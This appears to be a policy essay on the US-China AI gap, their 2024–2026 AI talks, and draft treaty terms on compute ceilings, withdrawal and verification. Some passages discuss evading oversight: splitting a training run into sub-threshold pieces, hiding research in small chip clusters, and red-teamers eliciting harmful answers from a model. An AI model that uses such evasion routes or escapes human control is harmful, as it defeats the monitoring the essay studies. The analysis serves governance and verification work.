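Sebastian Raschka gives the lowest estimate of the gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), he used scores on standard tests to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as Kimi, whereas the maker of a closed model keeps it on its own computers. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a gap about twice as wide in cybersecurity. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, put China eight months behind in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026.

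These figures don't show that the gap shrank from eight months in the spring to three in December, because Raschka's comes from general tests, Epoch's comes from one skill, and McGuire doesn't explain how he reached his. Raschka and Epoch also compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Their results are relevant to China because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but they would miss a better model that a Chinese company kept to itself.

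Test scores may make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. McGuire accuses Chinese companies of "distillation attacks", in which they train a model on the answers of a stronger American one. A model trained this way might match the original on familiar questions but do worse on long or unusual tasks.

A gap in months usually means the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. The gap matters more when the leader is improving quickly. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind has a quarter of the leader's capability, and one three months behind has about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, because it is unclear what exactly is doubling, but they show why a lead of a few months could matter in AI even though it would have meant little in battleships.

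The public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). If American companies finished models four months before releasing them, and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a public gap of three months would be a real gap of seven. Chinese companies may hold models back too, and outsiders know less about how long they wait.

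The United States has a larger lead over China in computing power than in model quality. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Epoch's estimate that China has about 10% of the world's total is compatible with this because it includes imported chips. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power might build an equally good model, but it could run only a tenth as many copies and fewer experiments to develop the next model.

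American officials describe the lead in stronger terms. Trump told Fox News in May that the United States was ahead "by a lot". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Both men were defending their own policies, but they could be right about chips while Raschka is right about models.

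### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, according to Fudan University, and held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement and no project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with technical agencies in a supporting role. China used the meeting to object to American chip controls.

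Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire describes this as an agreement that a human would always make the decision, which is slightly stronger than the published wording. Geopolitechs says that after Trump returned to office, the American government was lukewarm about reviving the AI talks.

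Trump and Xi revived talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Five days after they met, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet made a formal announcement. Bessent had spoken of a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor.

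The first round of AI talks under Trump took place in September, as part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports no result. Expectations had been low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, guessed in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time).

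Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements each government issued afterwards, which differ slightly. The American statement says the countries "established" a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese statement says they agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November. Both governments promised a channel for reporting incidents. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's name for the technology, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but the Chinese statement did not use it. If the governments could not agree on a name in writing, they will probably struggle to define which models a limit covers.

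The incident channel is the most practical measure the two countries have agreed on, but much of it is undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions. The first version would forbid a ship's defences to fire on incoming missiles without a human order, while the second would let both countries automate most of a battle. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI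 "always remains under human control".

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on safety, but it may be describing the same understanding. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

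| Meeting | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The "need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons" | Political statement, announced by the White House |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To "hold dialogue between the two governments" | Political promise, announced by China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents | Separate statements by each government; no formal agreement on AI |
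| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Spoken understanding, as Bessent described it |

None of the four is a treaty, and none provides for inspection or penalties. A government could ignore any of them without breaking international law.

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. EconoTimes still listed it as upcoming on 17 November. A week earlier, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had described the Shenzhen meeting as a step in the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the November dialogue. He had expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate round or any result on testing.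 The presidents can next discuss the subject at the G20 summit in mid-December.

### Should the lead come first?

Bessent thinks the American lead is already useful. In May he told CNBC that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China "because we are in the lead". *Bessent* (2026), a blog post on the interview, quotes him as doubting that the same talks would happen if China "were this far ahead of us". He goes further in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), giving the lead as the reason for Beijing's interest.

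The history of the talks doesn't support that last claim very well. McGuire, who wants a larger American lead, says China has long sought a dialogue on AI safety. The American government was the reluctant one in 2025. The American lead may explain why the United States feels safe talking, but it doesn't seem to explain why China wants to talk.

McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, and that reducing such risks will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks China cares more about falling behind and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. He cites the Geneva talks as evidence, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that China will not accept real limits as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

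McGuire sees three ways to change this. The United States could let China catch up and trust it to comply, which he considers reckless. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten both governments, as the Cuban missile crisis did before the first test ban. Or it could close the loopholes in its export controls and widen its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have more to fear from American AI, so it would accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. In the meantime, McGuire would hold talks on safety but keep export controls off the agenda. Keeping them off is harder now that the two governments have held their AI dialogue within the trade talks.

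China's foreign ministry describes the country's aims differently, saying that it and the United States should work together on governing AI. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows Beijing still promoting the talks after the Washington summit. China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in writing AI rules, which would give it allies against terms that favour the country leading in AI. Its complaint about chip controls fits McGuire's suspicion, but China might make the same complaint even if it sincerely wanted safety rules, since the controls are what it most wants to change.

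Published Chinese scholarship doesn't settle which reading is right. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, opens by repeating the foreign ministry's language about human civilisation almost word for word. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the working-level contacts agreed in September were an effort to make stable relations less dependent on the two presidents. McGuire reports a harsher view among leading Chinese military strategists. They describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to the United States hastened the Soviet decline.

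Bessent's reasoning also supports bargaining now. If American leverage comes from being ahead, and China might catch up, today's terms could be the best the United States will get. Nixon passed up a similar chance in 1969, when a ban on testing multiple warheads would still have been easy to check. McGuire would reply that China will not sign anything meaningful yet. Nobody has tested this, because the United States has not publicly offered to limit its own models in return. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

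Other analysts would keep talking without trying to sign limits. R Street's essay argues for this on the grounds that China would cheat. The former American officials in Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, support talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's progress and weak points. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, want regular contact in place before an emergency. Such talks avoid the commitment problem because neither side promises anything it would later want to break, but they also leave both sides free to build whatever they like.

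Each government could instead begin with rules for its own developers and loosen them if the other did not follow. So far, the United States has few such rules for China to match. Bessent said in May that everything American AI companies had done with the government was voluntary. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were slowing development, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a discouraging precedent for restraint without a bargain, though his officials hardly wanted those weapons. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries' belief in AI's competitive value makes bold joint action very difficult. That belief would make it even harder for either country to restrain its own developers if the other did not do the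 same.

### Would a larger lead win a signature?

The historical record partly supports McGuire. In 1922, when Japan could not hope to win a building race, it agreed to limit its fleet to three fifths the size of the American one. It also obeyed the chip agreement more readily after the United States imposed tariffs in 1987. But unlike China today, Japan in the 1980s relied on American protection.

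Countries far behind their rivals have more often refused agreements. Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan, his successors would not negotiate over missiles until they had nearly caught up, and China still rejects three-way nuclear limits with the United States and Russia.

McGuire could answer that in each of these cases the weaker side expected to catch up and did not fear an attack, so his conditions were not met. It is unclear whether a two-year lead would meet them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and it kept working on the bomb throughout that time. Two years is a much longer time in AI, as McGuire says, but China has already kept developing AI through four years of chip controls.

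Widening the lead would also take time. Even if Chinese progress stopped, an eight-month gap would grow by one month each month, taking 10 months to reach 18 months and 16 months to reach 24. If China improved at half the American pace, the gap would take 32 months to reach 24. At McGuire's rate of doubling every four months, American models would by then be 256 times as capable as they were when the campaign began. The countries would negotiate only after the period when limits might have been most useful.

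A larger lead could also make the United States less willing to bargain. McGuire's deal requires some limits on American AI, and a government two years ahead may refuse them, as Nixon and Kissinger refused to give up multiple warheads.

The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a shared fright does more to bring about agreements than a large lead does. McGuire says that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance before the crisis, and that a hotline and the test ban followed within a year. The Soviet Union was well behind in warheads throughout, so its relative weakness can't explain why it signed in 1963 and not earlier. The United States and China have now agreed on an incident channel for AI without a comparable crisis. The Shenzhen understanding also counts slightly against McGuire's view that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries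 would forgo the advantages of AI, though it would be stronger evidence if the governments published a text.

### What would hold China to it?

McGuire expects China to comply out of fear that superior American AI would detect cheating and help to punish it. That fear would last only as long as the lead. If China gained six months on the United States every year, a 24-month lead would be gone in four years, and an eight-month lead in sixteen months. The larger lead would give the United States more time, which has some value. But McGuire doesn't say what would keep China in the agreement once the lead was gone, and a campaign to cut China off from American chips would give it a strong reason to prepare for that point.

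McGuire's plan also removes one of the better reasons for China to stay in an agreement after catching up. Countries that caught up and stayed in their agreements mostly kept receiving something they wanted, such as protection or technology. China asks for access to chips, but McGuire would keep that out of the talks. China's main continuing benefit would then be American restraint. That could matter a lot to China even at parity, since each country would still have reason to fear what the other might build.

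Whether an agreement lasted would depend on how the United States used its lead. If American negotiators used a two-year advantage to win unequal terms, China would have more to gain by leaving once it caught up, as Japan's navy believed Japan did when it left the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934. If they settled for limits that China would still want at parity, the agreement would be more likely to last, but they would have much less need for a two-year lead to get it signed.

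## Terms for an AI agreement: what to limit, for how long, and how to leave

An AI agreement could limit how much computing power each country uses to train models, or what the models can do. That choice affects which country benefits while the United States is ahead and after China has caught up. On 8 September 2026, Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026), so the detailed proposals come from researchers and non-profit groups.

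### Ratio, ceiling or capability ban

Most of these proposals limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year.

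A ratio limit would let the United States train larger models than China. If both countries' algorithms improve threefold a year, the 5:3 ratio of 1922 would put China about five and a half months behind. A seven-month lead would require a ratio of about 1.9:1, and the 24-month lead that McGuire wants would require 9:1. The United States would gain at signing. Once China could match it without the treaty, the whole disadvantage of the ratio would fall on China. As algorithms improved, the lead would stay the same but both countries' models would get better, so a ratio alone would not stop either country from building something dangerous. China could also shorten the lead by copying American methods.

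A common ceiling would limit both countries to the same maximum size of training run. If it fell between the largest Chinese and American runs, only the United States would have to train smaller models at first. A ceiling below both would stop the United States from using its extra chips to train larger models, but American companies could keep using the better models they already had, and China could not train equally large ones. The 1963 test ban put newcomers at a similar disadvantage. Once the countries are level, a common ceiling favours neither in training, though the one with more chips could still run more copies of its models. Better algorithms steadily weaken the ceiling. After five years at the estimated rate of improvement, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing.

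A capability ban would forbid models that can do certain dangerous things. It restricts neither country until a model gets close to the limit, so the leader keeps its advantage at signing. But the leader would also reach the limit first, and the laggard could then catch up while the leader waited. If the two countries were at parity, both would have to stop at about the same time. Better algorithms do not directly loosen the limit, because testers examine the finished model, but they would let developers build a dangerous model with fewer chips and less chance of discovery.

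The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. As the economist Li Gan summarises the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. He adds that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. A capability ban lets the two governments postpone that dispute, which may make it the easiest of the three to sign.

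### A draft treaty with a common ceiling

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty sets these limits:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no new training runs. Developers may add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to models that existed before the treaty.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
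- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no oversight. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach this level.

By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed the upper limit. The authors chose a low figure because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could achieve as much after about four years and two months as a run at the treaty's original maximum could at the start. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. A single invention could equal about two years of such progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. The ceiling therefore depends on the research ban, which is harder to enforce because research is harder to observe than a large data centre. *How to Catch a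 GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as a violation takes less computing power, finding hidden facilities is the first task to become impossible.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that manages the details. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

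These vetoes stop either country from raising the ceiling alone, but they also let either country block a reduction. Better algorithms make a fixed ceiling less restrictive every year, so the country whose algorithms were improving fastest would have the most reason to block reductions. The ceiling could instead fall automatically each year unless both countries agreed to cancel the reduction. Neither could then block it alone, though they would first have to agree on how to measure progress in algorithms.

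The draft has no end date. A country may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. During those months it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, the remaining members may still use sabotage or military force against it if it appears to be building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that withdrawal is hard to prevent, and cite North Korea. Their terms might work against a small country, but neither the United States nor China is likely to surrender its chips when it believes its security is at stake. Either might instead break the treaty without notice, which would deprive the other of a year of warning. By contrast, Japan gave two years' notice when it left the Washington treaty.

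### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals, whose lowest compute thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and then proposed a capability ban of their own. Their conditional AI safety treaty uses a compute threshold only to pick out models that need closer examination. It works as follows:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold and revise it.
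2. They test models above it at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited auditors also check the developer's security and management.
3. If an institute finds an unacceptable risk, such as a loss of human control, the government concerned must make sure that development of the model is paused.

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post argues that governments could agree to such a treaty without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. It also suggests that the United States and China could govern computing power "on equal terms" instead of relying on today's American export controls. That would give China a continuing benefit, which the historical cases suggest is valuable, but it would take away much of the American lead in chips.

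The treaty depends on tests that do not yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability. Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A failed test can also be ambiguous, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

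Who does the testing also matters. Secrecy may mean that each country's institute can fully examine only models developed at home, so China would have to trust an American institute to halt American companies, and vice versa. Each institute would be under pressure to find nothing wrong, because the paper proposes pausing only the model that fails. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which announced the paper, describes the proposal more broadly as a pause on AI. If one dangerous model halted advanced training in both countries, the leading country could report the danger without giving up its lead, but the lagging country would have more reason to dispute the finding.

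### Finke's tests for loosening the limits

Most proposals say little about when their limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies relaxation conditions, which are tests that would raise a limit once the parties met them. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training compute, that some other country is behind but could catch up, and that the members cannot shut down each other's chips.

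Finke first looked at how comparable agreements end.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later extended without limit | Three months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months |
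| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1985 and 1987 | No exit for four years | One year |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with extensions of five | Six months |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No exit for three years | One year |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty requires three.) None of the eight specifies a result that would make the treaty unnecessary. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before the goal is met.

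He then judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to comply only on paper. Preservation of sovereignty means a government can still get out if it changes its mind. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition, and precedent means earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. Finke ranks the criteria in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He also assumes an American lead of about seven months, and thinks a larger one would let the parties put even more weight on accuracy.

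| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
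| Tests that a new body sets later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

Progress in safety research and preparedness scores highest on the criterion that matters most to Finke. The scores are his own judgements, and some look generous. He gives the absence of incidents a medium score for accuracy, yet he warns that somebody could stage incidents to keep the limits in place, and that a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

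Nobody has yet written a good test of preparedness. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe, but governments might not accept its view of which risks matter. The parties could instead require mathematical proofs of safety, which many developers consider out of reach. Or they could pay people to try to make a model produce harmful answers. In a private trial Finke cites, nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions in about 3,000 hours. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the private trial would have loosened its limits too early.

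Finke therefore recommends applying the limits for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Its proposal would take effect only if the parties accepted it. If they could not agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits for two more or let them end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, whose members agreed to study the ozone layer two years before they adopted binding limits. Finke would impose the limits from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

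A weakness of this recommendation is that either the United States or China could end the limits at year five by rejecting both the tests and the extension. Finke does not say what happens if only one side wants the extension, but he describes it as something the parties agree on. The country more willing to race would have more leverage in negotiating the tests, just as Fearon expects the side with less to lose from having no deal to get better terms.

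### How much notice is enough?

Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events on four months' notice. He has in mind an outsider buying enough chips to match the members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider could do this, he would leave the clause out.

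The same clause would also apply if China or the United States left to race the other. Suppose China gives notice, builds a data centre during the four months and starts training the day it is free. The United States starts preparing when it receives the notice but needs 12 months, the shortest construction time that Finke found planned for the very largest sites. It is then exposed for eight months. How much that matters depends on how far behind China starts. If the treaty has frozen the American frontier, and China covers the distance as fast as American companies once did, then:

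months China is ahead = US response time − notice − early warning − China's distance behind

A negative result means that China never gets ahead. The table shows how long China would be ahead.

| China's distance behind | 4 months' notice | 4 months' notice and 3 months' early warning | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 5 months | 0 |
| 3 months | 5 months | 2 months | 0 |
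| 7 months | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the United States left instead, China would have no lead to fall back on, and a seven-month gap would grow to 15 months before China could respond. A long notice period for withdrawal therefore protects the laggard more than the leader at signing, and protects both equally once they reach parity.

Gan models the catching up more carefully. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as it approaches the paused leader, so it needs 12 months to draw level. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap has not changed. Interpolating between his figures suggests that after a pause of about 14 months, four months' notice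 would no longer protect a leader that needs 12 months to respond. By the end of the second year, that leader would need more than six months' notice. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the leader would need nearly eight months' notice.

These numbers come from a scenario, and a brief lead may not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly overtakes the leader still finishes second after the leader restarts, because the follower's research is slow. The eight months would matter if a country could use a temporary lead to do lasting harm, such as through cyberattacks. The exposure would be shorter if the remaining country already had enough chips doing permitted work and only had to switch them to training.

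Detecting a breach a month earlier adds as much time as an extra month of notice, and it also helps against a country that cheats without giving notice. But detection has to get faster as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, discovering a breach after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

Longer notice would hurt members in the case that worried Finke. If members had to wait 12 months to leave and an outsider needed only four to build, the outsider would have eight months to itself. The treaty could avoid this with one clause that lets members quickly suspend the treaty together when an outsider approaches the limit, and another that requires a year's notice from a member leaving on its own.

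### Fixed terms and revision

Finke warns that if an agreement has an end date, developers who expect the limits to lapse would use the remaining time to prepare, and would know when to lobby. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, each country would have about a thousand times as much after five years. If the limits lapsed then, both could start enormous training runs on the same day. Raising the ceiling in steps, as Finke prefers, would make the final change smaller but would start loosening the limits earlier.

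A known end date also makes cheating less useful near the end, because the other side will soon be free to train again. In Gan's main example, both countries have good reason to keep to a pause for about 19 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them. By then the follower would need about seven months to catch up, so cheating could not put it ahead if the pause was due to end within that time. A pause of up to about 26 months could therefore last its full term. Plan A's pause and Finke's first period are both longer, at five years. Cheaper monitoring would allow a longer pause, and so would an agreement to share the same standard of safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable. The payoffs behind these figures are invented, so the figures support shorter terms only in a general way.

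The historical cases also support this, since every agreement with a set end date lasted until that date. By contrast, South Korea's missile limits apparently had no renewal date, and the country may have broken them during the long talks on revising them. A government has more reason to ignore outdated terms if it cannot get them changed.

Reviews would have to be frequent to keep up with AI. The Scher draft schedules them every three years. If algorithms improved at the estimated rate, a training run at the end of that period could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start. With yearly reviews, the factor would be three. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, a schedule better suited to a technical body than to presidents. But a review helps only if it can lead to a decision, and one critic complains in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*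 that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions.

The rule for what happens when the parties disagree may matter more than how often they meet. Under Finke's terms the limits could lapse after five years, which rewards the country that wants to race. Under the Scher draft they continue indefinitely, which favours whichever country gains most from better algorithms and could push the other towards breaking the treaty. A middle course would be a term of two or three years that renews automatically for one more year unless a party objects well in advance. A country that wanted to end the limits would have to say so while they still applied, giving the other time to offer new terms or prepare for them to end.

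## Keeping an AI agreement credible: inspection, hardware locks and reassurance

Notice periods and renewal dates help only if each country believes the other is keeping to the limits in the meantime. Inspectors and specially built chips could provide evidence of that. The leader could also reassure the laggard or pay it to comply, and either side could threaten to sabotage the other if it cheats. Few of these measures work equally well before and after the laggard catches up.

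### The inspection trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough for the inspecting country to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather use the information against its host than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides can't agree.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors therefore never saw enough to convince other governments that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

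How closely inspectors have to look depends on how quickly a cheat could succeed. For a patient country, Coe and Vaynman's condition for compliance is roughly:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward for compliance that the other side could offer and then withdraw. G is what the cheating side gains from success, compared with being caught, and k is the programme's cost.

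Suppose S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need a 33% chance of detecting it. At 20%, they need an 88% chance. As a laggard gains skill and chips, it can cheat faster, so inspectors need to watch it more closely at parity than when it signed the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying. The difficulty is that inspectors might also learn other secrets. In an appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, as they could at parity.

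Data centres hold many such secrets. They store a model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas inspectors can't acquire missiles by counting them. While the United States is ahead, Chinese inspectors in American data centres might therefore be able to steal the models that give it the lead. American inspectors in China would find less worth copying, but they could learn where to aim an attack. If China caught up, the two countries would risk similar losses, which should make equal inspections easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to expose more in a state that controls its press and conceals more of its affairs, so China would still have an extra reason for caution.

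### What inspectors could check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors must confirm two things: that a country uses its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no large hidden supply. The paper describes six largely independent methods: security features in chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The last three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal staff. A determined government could probably get around the three technical methods until engineers improve them.

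*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and some help from the country under inspection. It also lists work that would have to start early, including tracking chips and protecting model weights from theft.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 methods by how ready they were. Governments can already use site visits, electricity records and cloud companies' billing data. Software has recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to fool it. The methods a treaty would need most, such as counters on each chip that record its calculations, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to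 four years to develop the counters, and that equipping enough data centres would take another four. A programme that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, well after the 2029 signing in Plan A and possibly after the American lead has gone.

A developer can also hide a training run by splitting it up. BLOOM, an openly available language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. According to an analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory disguise a run of that size as 58 runs of 10²² operations, the level below which the Scher draft treaty requires no oversight.

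One recent design tries to avoid the trade-off by giving inspectors evidence they can't read. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that works in three steps:

1. The device sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It removes features in which the operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of signals.
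2. It turns the remaining data into hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing them, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything that the inspectors receive.
3. The operator keeps the original data. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work would have produced them.

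If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The design protects the leader's secrets better than a visit would, and it works the same way whichever country is ahead. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The operator could still do forbidden work if the results stayed inside the data centre, and somebody would have to make sure the building had no other connections. The device also would not cover undeclared data centres.

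Bans on research are even harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. His 28 suggestions for enforcing a ban include cash rewards for whistleblowers and full-time inspectors inside AI companies. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut it to 1–10% of its earlier level.

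Scher also expects AI systems to do much of this research soon. They are easy to copy and harder to find than human experts, and a secret project with few human staff would have few potential whistleblowers. The methods that governments could use soonest may therefore weaken while China is catching up.

### Building the limits into chips

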